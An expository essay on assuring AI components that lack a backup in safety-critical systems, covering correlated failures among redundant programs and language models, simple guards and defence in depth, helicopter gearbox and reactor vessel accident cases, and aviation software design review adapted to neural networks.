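# Assuring AI systems that have no backup: design review, service history and limits on use

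## Why some failures can be neither removed nor backed up

In safety engineering, assurance means giving justified reasons to believe that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated bound. Regulators ask for such reasons before they let an airliner or a reactor protection system into service. Engineers normally provide them by removing the faults they can find and adding backups for whatever might still go wrong. But for some components, nobody can find all the faults, and there is no backup that would catch a failure in time. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, are often like this. The usual example is the software a driverless car uses to pick out pedestrians in camera images.

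*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the vocabulary of dependable computing to AI. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. A failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its specification states or its users expect. The cause of a failure is a fault, which may be a broken part or a design mistake. The fault first produces an error, a wrong value inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure. If a corroded wire makes a boiler controller store the wrong temperature, the wire is the fault and the stored number is the error. A failure occurs only if the burner then stays on when it should go off.

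Engineers have three classic strategies for dealing with faults. Fault avoidance means designing and checking so rigorously that errors never arise. Fault tolerance, which includes backups, lets errors arise but detects and corrects them before they become failures. Failure management and resilience limits the damage from failures. For example, a train that breaks down and rolls to a halt has failed safely, and a railway can revise its signalling after a crash. Traditional safety-critical engineering relies mainly on avoidance, uses tolerance chiefly against hardware failures, and keeps resilience as a last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby think avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI, because nobody understands the inside of a trained network well enough to vouch that it has no faults.

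### How rare is rare enough

The bound on failures depends on what the failure would do. Engineers count a reactor shutdown system's failures per demand because it sits idle until it is needed, but they set the bound for flight controls per hour because those work all the time. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance means about one failure in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. They associate the first two with the lower grades of existing standards for aircraft software and industrial control. They add a level of one in a trillion for AI systems that might threaten human survival, though they call all these allocations speculative.

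The US Federal Aviation Administration wants any airliner failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the combined operating lives of all aircraft of a type. The aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about ninety minutes each, so the limit is roughly one such failure in a billion flight hours.

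Driverless cars may need to fail about as rarely as airliners. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A driverless car ten times safer would have about one, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is about three per 100 million hours. The public may not accept that rate. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby find a target of 100 or 1,000 times better than a human driver plausible, which would put the required rate near or below the airliner figure. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, since the test would have to run for something like a billion hours without a failure.

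### What a second channel buys

When no single part is reliable enough, engineers usually use two. Suppose two protective channels do the same job, each fails once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only when both do. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the system fails once in a million demands.

Random faults in two copies of a product can be nearly independent. A crack in one pump, for example, has little effect on the bearings of the other. But a design fault is in every copy from the start, so a second copy that receives the same input as the first gives the same wrong output at the same moment. If the fault shows up once in 1,000 demands, two identical channels will fail together once in 1,000 demands, and the backup gives no protection against it.

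Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate channels fail for the same reason. Write p for the failure probability of one channel and β for the share of its failures that hit both. Then, approximately,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is one in 1,000 and β is a tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if the channels failed independently, and the shared term accounts for over 99% of that rate. Adding a third channel does not help if the shared cause disables all three. To achieve even two failures in a million demands, the designers would have to reduce β, the shared fraction of failures, to about one in 1,000.

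At the highest reliability levels, nobody can show that the probability of two channels failing together is low enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Shared failures of two good channels are so rare that nobody can run the channels long enough to count them, which is the same problem that defeats testing. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, though they allow that modest confidence in independence is possible.

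### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software does not wear out, so every fault in a program is a design fault, and running a second copy protects only against hardware faults. In the 1970s this led to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from one specification. The versions run in parallel and a voter takes the majority output, so the method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

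In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Multi-version programming was already in service on the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and at Swedish State Railways, which had a pair around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Some advocates had even suggested that, with a voter in place, hobbyists could supply the software by mail order. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately on a hard problem still tend to make mistakes in the same places. They also knew of an aircraft that had crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

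Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on the same one million random cases. For each case, the experimenters compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

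Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

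Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true mathematically, but the comparison has limited precision and fails in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. These shared faults appeared at both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

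Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their experiment. It covered one problem, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may deliver less than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that the method is useless. Some of its proponents still attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about what they had done.

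Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language seems to have done little to reduce joint failures. Shape of Code calculated the figures within each language and found 426 joint failures for Pascal and 424 for Rust, compared with six expected for each under independence.

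Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, taken over all 17,296 possible trios. About two thirds of the trios never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, and for ordinary software it may well be. For a safety claim, the comparison with independent failures matters more. If the programs had failed independently, a typical trio would have failed less than once in the million cases (three times the square of 387 in a million is about 0.45 in a million). Voting would then have cut failures to about a thousandth, rather than a third.

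### When the channels are AI models

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes despite their separate training runs, so using one to check another may catch fewer errors than a developer hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement so far, based on the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

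Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tries to allow for part of this by keeping each model's preference for certain option positions in the comparison. It still finds confident mistakes that models from different providers appear to share, but it used only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons is not statistically significant. The reason for a shared mistake hardly matters for a backup. As Knight and Leveson remarked about their programs, two versions failing on the same input is a problem in operation whatever the cause.

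More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide, even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that judge other models' answers, which is close to the job of a safety checker. On one benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges alone, so using different providers did not make the errors more independent. The correlation between a leading judge and one with openly available weights was only 0.07, but the leading judges were also more accurate on that benchmark. A developer who wants an independent checker may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

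Even in a large committee of models, voting cannot correct an error on a problem that every member gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models in a pool that included GPT-5.5 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 8.1%). Correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about half as many of these total failures, so pairwise figures, although already poor, can still understate how often a whole committee fails. Voting can also give worse results than using the best single model. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same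 wrong option 87% of the time and outvoted the right answer.

These percentages come from multiple-choice tests, which are very different from tasks like braking a car, so none of them can be used directly as β for a real system. But models also share errors in forecasting, a less artificial task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. A designer who assumed that a tenth of the failures were shared would probably be too optimistic.

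### A guard simpler than the thing it guards

A backup does not have to be another AI, though, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise trusting the AI as little as possible. They argue that strong assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a part works. Nobody has that for a trained network, so strong assurance should rest on another part that people do understand. They would surround the AI with guards, simpler components that monitor its behaviour during operation and intervene when it breaks a safety rule.

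Sometimes a separate system can guard against an AI's failures. For example, an unmanned aircraft under AI control may endanger nobody as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can tell where the aircraft is, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary, so the safety claim holds however badly the AI flies. Similarly, when an AI writes program code or draws up a schedule, it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at the result if a trustworthy tool can check it.

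For harder cases they recommend defence in depth, which means several layers of protection with different functions, as in a nuclear power plant. The plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards the edge of safe operation, and a shutdown system stops it if all else fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strict bound. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent. A driverless car could similarly have an AI driver, a second and more cautious AI, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake behind both. If the AI driver took an object ahead for a cardboard box and meant to drive over it, the cautious AI would change lanes. Without the cautious AI, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car hard. The diversity between the two AIs then has to support only the modest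 claim that the brake will seldom have to act.

Engineers should build such a guard where they can, because a review team can then assess a component it understands instead of millions of trained parameters. But many learned components do jobs for which no such guard exists.

### Where no guard will do

The most common obstacle is perception. A guard checks an action against a picture of the surroundings, and if that picture comes from the AI, it includes the AI's mistakes, so the guard will also miss a pedestrian the AI missed. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in many systems it is difficult to provide guards that do not depend on AI to perceive the world. Simple sensors avoid this dependence but detect less. Radar with an emergency brake deals with things straight ahead, while one US study sorted human-driven crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association,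 current emergency brakes worked moderately well against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions.

Giving the guard its own AI perception brings back the correlated errors and adds the problem of deciding which system to rely on when the two disagree. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). In the 5.6 seconds before impact, it switched back and forth between classifying the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and its tracking software never produced a stable prediction of her path. Developers now have better methods of combining sensor data than the one Uber used, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure those either.

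Even the decision to switch the system off outside its approved conditions can depend on the same unreliable perception. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car approved only for motorways in daylight and good weather. The car can use satellite positioning to determine its location, but it needs computer vision to detect fog. Designers also cannot count on software that flags unfamiliar objects. A network learns only the features its training task required, so the software may miss an object that is new in some other respect.

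A second obstacle is that a guard that detects a failure also needs a safe state to put the system in. The Gothenburg signals could turn red, and a reactor can shut down, though a complete shutdown may need expert operators. Stopping is less safe for a car, because braking to a standstill in the fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. If the guard brakes too readily, the AI must also avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it. When a system advises on urgent medical treatment, withholding the advice can also harm the patient.

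Sometimes nobody can tell in time that an output is wrong. OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper can insert phrases that no one spoke, and in medical records that can mean a wrong list of prescribed drugs. Nothing distinguishes the invented phrases from the rest of the transcript. Human reviewers may not catch such errors, because people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. They can also miss a fault that their instruments show plainly. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the healthy engine after a fan blade broke in the other one. Several instruments, as well as passengers and cabin crew, indicated which engine had failed, but the pilots kept to their first interpretation of the smoke in the cabin, and 47 people died. AI reviewers can miss errors for a different reason. Kim and colleagues showed that a model which grades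 other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

In any of these situations the system fails about as often as the learned component does, so the safety claim has to rest on evidence about the component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical that such evidence can meet their standard in most current applications, though they allow that a modest bound may be possible where the hazards to life are less immediate. Certain aircraft parts likewise have no backup and could cause a catastrophe if they failed, but aviation regulators approve them because three kinds of evidence are still available. In a design review, people independent of the designers can examine the component's development, from its requirements to its test results. Operators can provide a service history that records how long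 the component has run, under what conditions and with what failures. Whoever approves the component can also set limits on where and how much it is used, based on what the other evidence supports.

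## How engineers approve physical parts that have no backup

A helicopter cannot fly without its main rotor and has no backup for it. The same is true of some of the gears that drive the rotor. Regulators still let helicopters carry passengers because manufacturers can show that these parts are very unlikely to break. Nuclear engineers make a similar case for the steel vessel around a reactor core. Both methods have sometimes failed, and investigators then found which parts of the evidence were weak.

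### The American rules for rotors

Under US federal regulations (14 CFR 29.547), the manufacturer of a large helicopter must identify every rotor failure that would prevent continued safe flight or a safe landing, and must say how it will minimise the likelihood of each. Section 29.917 requires a similar assessment of the gearbox and shafts that drive the rotor.

Section 29.547 sets no numerical limit like the airliner limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. In its notice *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Rotorcraft Issues* (2001), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an advisory committee to review the rules on critical parts, and the committee passed the task to a working group. In draft guidance from 2003, the group defined "minimize" as reducing the likelihood as far as is technically feasible and economically justifiable. So the manufacturer has to show that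 it took every reasonable measure, rather than that the part meets a stated failure rate.

The work starts with a failure analysis. Engineers go through the rotor item by item and record what each one does, how and why it could fail, when in the flight a failure would be worst, what else it would damage and how anybody would notice. Some failures are dormant, meaning that they stay hidden until something else breaks, and the engineers analyse each of these together with at least one other failure. For every hazardous or catastrophic failure they then choose one or more "compensating provisions". The working group listed these:

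| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Design features such as safety factors | Make the part stronger than its expected loads require, or give the load a second path |
| Critical-part control | Keeps every copy the same as the design that passed the tests |
| Fatigue evaluation | Estimates how much repeated loading the part can take, which gives it a retirement life in flight hours |
| Flight limitations | Keep the loads within those the designers assumed |
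| Emergency procedures | Tell the crew what to do when a failure begins |
| Inspections | Find the damage, or the conditions that lead to it, before the part fails |
| Preventive maintenance | Replaces parts before they are likely to fail, and checks items whose failure would be dormant |
| Special assembly procedures and tests | Prevent or catch mistakes in putting the part together |
| Safety devices and health monitoring | Pick up early signs of damage between inspections, such as unusual vibration or metal particles in the oil |

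Only a second load path is a backup in the ordinary sense. The other measures make failure less likely or give people time to act, and most of them work only if the failure analysis correctly identified how the part would fail. For example, an inspector who checks the surface for cracks will miss one that grows beneath it.

The FAA introduced section 29.602, its rule for controlling critical parts, in *Harmonization of Critical Parts Rotorcraft Regulations* (1999). A part is critical if its failure could be catastrophic and if it has characteristics that must be controlled to keep it sound. "Catastrophic" here means that a pilot of ordinary skill could not land safely by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning without engine power. A critical characteristic may be a dimension, surface finish, material or manufacturing step that must not vary.

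The manufacturer lists its critical parts and controls these characteristics for as long as the part exists. Under the draft guidance, drawings and work sheets carry the words "Critical Part", and records trace each part or batch back through its manufacture. Operators report unusual wear and send affected parts back. If the manufacturer changes the design, the production process or the expected loads, it must reassess the effect on fatigue. One commenter wanted the FAA to require a numerical target for the risk that a defective critical part goes undetected. The FAA declined because its general quality assurance rules already covered defective parts.

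These controls keep each copy faithful to the design, including any flaw in it.

### The same gear, twice

The Super Puma helicopters that carried oil workers over the North Sea had such a flaw. In the later EC 225 LP model, the main gearbox slows the engines' roughly 23,000 revolutions per minute to 265 at the rotor. In the last stage, eight planet gears circle a central sun gear inside a toothed ring. To save space, the inside of each planet gear is also the outer track of its roller bearing, so damage to the bearing surface is damage to the gear. If one planet gear breaks, the pieces can jam the stage and burst the casing that holds the rotor on.

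On 1 April 2009 an AS 332 L2 Super Puma, registered G-REDL, crashed off the coast of Scotland, killing all 16 people aboard. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear in the gearbox in its *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011). The gearbox had chip detectors, which are magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil. Maintenance staff found a particle on one of them 36 flying hours before the crash, but mistook it for plating material. The operator and the manufacturer then misunderstood each other in calls and emails, and nobody opened the part of the gearbox that the particle came from. The day before the crash, equipment on board recorded 667 chip warnings, but the ground station raised no alert and nobody looked into them.

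The monitoring fell short, as well as the people using it. The AAIB found that after that one particle, the existing detection methods gave no further sign of damage except a few chip warnings in the last minutes of the flight, which the crew could not see. Vibration monitoring had only a limited ability to detect damage in these bearings. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox, meant to keep debris out of the lower section, also kept it away from some of the detectors. In a similar Puma accident in 1980, by contrast, the failing gear had shed large quantities of metal for weeks.

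European regulators had the ring of magnets removed and ordered more frequent inspections. The AAIB also recommended that the manufacturer, now called Airbus Helicopters, examine rejected gearbox parts closely enough to understand every defect.

Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, the rotor came off an EC 225 LP helicopter (LN-OJF) near the Norwegian island of Turøy, killing all 13 people aboard. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) again found a fatigue fracture in one of the eight planet gears (*Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway*, 2018). This time, maintenance checks had found no metal on the detectors since the gearbox was installed in that helicopter, and the vibration data showed no unusual trend.

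The certification case had assumed that a worn bearing surface would spall, or shed flakes, and that the detectors would catch the flakes before the gear broke. Instead, a crack started at a tiny pit in the surface and grew down into the gear, which shed only 28 square millimetres of metal before the accident. The detectors caught 12% of particles from that part of the gearbox. If each particle had an independent 12% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of n would be 1 − 0.88ⁿ, which is 98% for thirty particles but only 32% for three. Such a detector is therefore much more likely to catch heavy spalling than a crack that releases very little metal. According to AIBN, nobody fully understood how the detection system performed until after the second accident.

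### What the rejected gears could have shown

The retirement lives did not prevent the failure either. Engineers had calculated the gear's limit of 20,000 flight hours for a broken tooth, but the crack began on the bearing side. That side had only an operating limit based on reliability, which Airbus had cut from 6,600 hours in the older model to 4,400 in the EC 225 LP because the loads were higher. The gearbox that failed had flown about 1,340 hours since new, less than a third of that limit, and the cracks had developed within the last 260 hours.

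In service, fewer than 10% of these planet gears ever reached the limit, a sign that something was wrong with it. Overhaul workshops rejected the rest early, mostly for dents, corrosion and pitting. This could mean that inspections were catching damaged gears in time, or equally that the designers had misjudged how the gears wore out. Cutting open some of the rejected gears might have settled the matter, but AIBN found that Airbus had not done this with any of those scrapped at overhaul, so nobody knows whether they had similar cracks.

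The evidence available after the 2009 accident was incomplete, but it was enough to cast doubt on the old assumption. According to the FAA's case study *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, Airbus and the European regulator, EASA, maintained that nothing in that accident had pointed to a crack that grows below the surface with little spalling. Their position has some support, because investigators never recovered the piece of the gear in which the crack began. But the AAIB had noted that the damage did not entirely fit ordinary spalling, and its stress analysis showed that a deep enough crack could spread through the gear. It had also found two spalled gears from other gearboxes with cracks that had grown through the hardened surface layer.

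The approval of the EC 225 LP had also relied on past experience. Its planet gears were the same as those in the AS 332 L2, so the regulators accepted an older fatigue rule for them, supported by the earlier certification and the service record. They did not require a full damage tolerance assessment, which determines whether a part can carry its load for a set time with a crack already in it. But the new helicopter put heavier loads on the gears than the one that had produced the service record.

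After the second accident, EASA banned gears with one supplier's bearings, which had the higher contact stress and had spalled more often. It shortened the service life of the other gears and required a better device for collecting particles. It also changed the general rules, so manufacturers must now explicitly consider this type of fatigue and demonstrate that their chip detectors work. Previously, they only had to install the detectors. EASA had lifted its flight ban in October 2016, while the Norwegian investigation was still open. The FAA kept its own ban until 2021.

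AIBN thought these measures probably made another accident less likely, but the data did not conclusively rule out the same kind of crack in the gears still flying. It recommended a sturdier gearbox whose safety would not depend only on detecting damage. European rules already forbid design features that "experience has shown to be hazardous or unreliable" (EASA, *Easy Access Rules for Large Rotorcraft*, 2022), but this rule can apply only once that experience exists.

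### Making a burst vessel incredible

A reactor pressure vessel holds the core and its cooling water under high pressure. If it burst, the plant's other safety systems might not be able to contain the radioactive material. British engineers call the safety case for such a component an "incredibility of failure" argument. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) treats this argument as an exception to the normal practice of showing that a plant has enough physical layers of protection.

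Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not encourage operators to argue that a gross failure can be discounted. Its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), allows the argument only if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable or the operator cannot show that they are acceptable. ONR also considers any claim of a failure rate much lower than one in 10 million to one in 100 million per vessel per year implausible, however good the evidence. Nobody could confirm such a rate by counting failures, since 400 reactors would need 25,000 years to accumulate 10 million vessel-years. *Optimization of Inservice Inspection of Pressure Vessels*, a 1975 paper, cited studies that put the risk of a disruptive failure from fatigue cracks at no more than one in 100,000 to one in a million per vessel-year.

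The argument therefore rests on engineering evidence, which British engineers commonly divide into four "legs". The first is sound design and manufacture, with a proven type of steel, an established design code, controlled welding and independent inspection. Another is testing, which includes breaking samples of the steel and welds to measure their toughness, and filling the finished vessel with water at high pressure.

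For the fracture analysis, engineers assume that the vessel has a crack anyway and calculate whether it could run through the wall. In the simplest textbook form, the stress intensity at the tip of a crack of length a is

K = Yσ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the wall and Y depends on the shape of the crack and the component. The crack runs when K reaches the toughness of the steel. Because a is under a square root, steel that is half as tough can tolerate a crack only a quarter as long. The engineers then compare the crack the vessel could tolerate at the end of its life with the smallest one that inspectors can reliably find, after allowing for growth and for the embrittling effect of radiation. ONR looks for a ratio of at least two. If inspectors can find a 10 mm crack and it might grow to 12 mm, for example, the vessel should be able to tolerate one of 24 mm.

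The remaining leg is forewarning. Leak detectors and repeated inspections are supposed to reveal damage in time to shut down, and samples of the vessel's steel show how its properties change in service. Forewarning is credible only if the vessel fails gradually, so ONR expects operators to demonstrate that too.

*Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components*, a paper on British practice, calls the approach "conceptual defence-in-depth". The operator has several arguments instead of several physical barriers, and a weakness in one argument should not be enough to cause a failure. But a single cause can make several arguments fail. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to judge each argument separately and look for anything that could undermine more than one.

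### The forge at Le Creusot

At the Flamanville 3 reactor in France, the failure was in manufacturing. Areva forged the domed top and bottom of the reactor vessel at its works in Le Creusot. When regulators asked for evidence that the forgings met the rules throughout, Areva cut up another dome made by the same process. In 2014 the tests showed about 0.30% carbon near the centre of the outer surface, where the specification allowed at most 0.22%. Too much carbon makes steel more brittle. In an impact test, samples from the central region absorbed an average of 52 joules, below the required average of 80.

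ONR links the problem to a change in process. Carbon tends to collect in the part of an ingot that solidifies last, and the forge should have removed that part. But it had used larger ingots than for earlier reactors and a different casting method, which made the carbon-rich steel harder to remove. The method for making such a large piece was not well established, even though the type of steel was. The regulator eventually accepted the bottom dome, subject to further inspections, but accepted the top one only for temporary use, with replacement then due in 2025.

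In 2016 Areva also disclosed irregularities in the manufacturing files of some 400 parts made at Le Creusot since 1965, including altered or missing test results. False records are worse for this kind of safety case than a bad forging, because one false entry can weaken the fracture analysis, the inspections and the manufacturing review, which seem independent of each other. The fracture analysis takes its toughness values from the records, inspectors use them to decide where to look, and reviewers rely on them to confirm that the manufacturer followed the process.

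Factory inspections have also let large defects through. In 2012 inspectors found thousands of cracks in the vessel of the Belgian reactor Doel 3, which had been running since 1982. Hydrogen trapped in the steel had caused them during manufacture. The original inspections could have detected the cracks and should have reported them, and according to ONR nobody has explained why they did not. At Sizewell A in England, inspections in 1996 revealed cracks up to 25 mm deep in boiler shells 57 mm thick. These cracks dated from heat treatment in the early 1960s, and the choice of an unusual steel contributed to them.

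None of these vessels burst. That is some evidence for using several lines of argument, because at Doel 3 the Belgian regulator could still conclude from analysis that the vessel tolerated its cracks. It is weak evidence for a failure rate of one in 10 million, since a far less reliable vessel would probably have survived too.

### Could the method work for a trained network?

The method depends on knowing how the material fails. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes how manufacturers built high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood how they failed, so for decades designers learned from explosions. Trained networks are closer to those boilers than to a modern reactor vessel. Engineers have no equation, like the one for cracks, for how large a flaw in a network's parameters can be before the network fails to detect a pedestrian, so they cannot calculate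 a margin of two. The difference from physical parts is one of degree, since the Super Puma's engineers also misjudged how their gear would crack, but they had a theory that the investigators could correct.

Metal damage also usually takes time to develop. Even the crack in LN-OJF may have grown for up to 260 flight hours, and a better detector might have caught it. A network with fixed parameters does not wear out, so an inspector has no early damage to find. It can handle a million images correctly and fail on the next because that image is the first of its kind. Retiring the network after a set number of hours would therefore achieve little, although limits on where people use it may help. Monitoring can still show that the network's surroundings have changed or that its errors are becoming more frequent, but that is not the same as seeing a particular failure coming.

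Inspection is a less obvious problem. A network's developer can read every parameter exactly, whereas the inside of a forged steel dome can be inspected only with ultrasound or by cutting it open. But the developer does not know which parameters are the critical characteristics or how far each may vary. The developer can also make perfect copies, which removes the variation between parts that section 29.602 exists to control, but not design faults.

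The evidence for a metal part holds only while the part and its use stay the same, and even small changes can matter. In 1986 a Chinook helicopter broke up near the Shetland Islands, killing 45 of the 47 people aboard, after a gear in its forward transmission fractured. The manufacturer had switched the gear to a different steel alloy, and the FAA notes that the change counted as a minor modification and skipped the testing it would normally have needed. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters at once, and nobody can yet tell from the parameters whether the change is minor. Under the helicopter rules, a careful manufacturer would have to treat each retrained version as a new part.

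## Design review of a learned component

Neither ordinary aircraft software nor a neural network shows early damage that inspectors could find. Regulators still approve ordinary software for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, mainly on the basis of a design review. European regulators and two standards bodies are now trying to adapt that review to trained networks.

### How reviewers check ordinary aircraft software

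The review follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. Before anyone writes code, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's design assurance level, which sets how many objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
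|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is something the manufacturer must demonstrate, for example that the detailed requirements are accurate and consistent. An independent check is done by someone other than the author, though both may work for the same company. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives need an independent check. The regulator or its delegates also audit samples of the work at several points between the first plans and the final approval.

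Much of the review consists of tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe a landing aid for small aircraft that their company, Daedalean, developed and studied with the FAA. A neural network finds the outline of the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result over time and shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal glide path.

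Tracing works well for the ordinary part. A system requirement might be that the display shows the height error. The software requirement is then to calculate this error from the aircraft's position and the chosen glide path, and a more detailed requirement gives the formula and units. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code, and a tester writes tests for each requirement. The reviewer follows these links forward to find requirements that were never coded, and backward to find code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

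A tool also records which parts of the code run during the tests. Any part that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Suppose the program shows guidance only if a runway is in view and the image is clear. Level B needs two tests, one in which guidance appears and one in which it does not. Level A needs three to show that each condition matters: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false.

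### Where the tracing breaks

Engineers can still write a high-level requirement for the network, such as locating the runway's edges to within a certain number of pixels. But nobody can write the detailed requirements that should come next, describing how those edges look in every light, at every distance and on every surface. If anybody could, a programmer could write the code and the network would be unnecessary. Thousands of example images replace the detailed requirements, and training uses them to set the network's parameters.

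In a learned component, traceability breaks down between the high-level requirement and the parameters, which nobody can review one by one like lines of code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on a draft standard for machine learning, identifies the same problem, because a machine has produced the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

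The program that runs the network remains easy to trace. It multiplies parameters by pixel values and adds up the results, and a reviewer can check every line. But a single test image runs nearly every line, and would do so even if the parameters were random numbers, so complete code coverage is almost no evidence that the network finds runways.

The search for unintended functions also fails. A network might learn to recognise a runway by the large painted numbers at its end, and then do badly where the paint has worn off. A reviewer would not find this problem in any line of code. Balduzzi and colleagues looked for such problems by blurring parts of runway images to see which ones affected the network's answer. This can expose a bad cue in the images they tested, but it cannot show what the network relies on in other images.

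### What EASA proposes instead

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency wanted to shift the review towards the data, the training process and the evidence that a network will work adequately on images it has not seen. EASA described the aim as opening the black box "as much as practicable".

Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests coming up the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, extended this to a W in a joint project called "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks". After setting the requirements, developers collect data, plan the training, train the network and verify it. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the converted version may behave differently. Finally, an independent reviewer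 checks that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data covered the conditions in the requirements.

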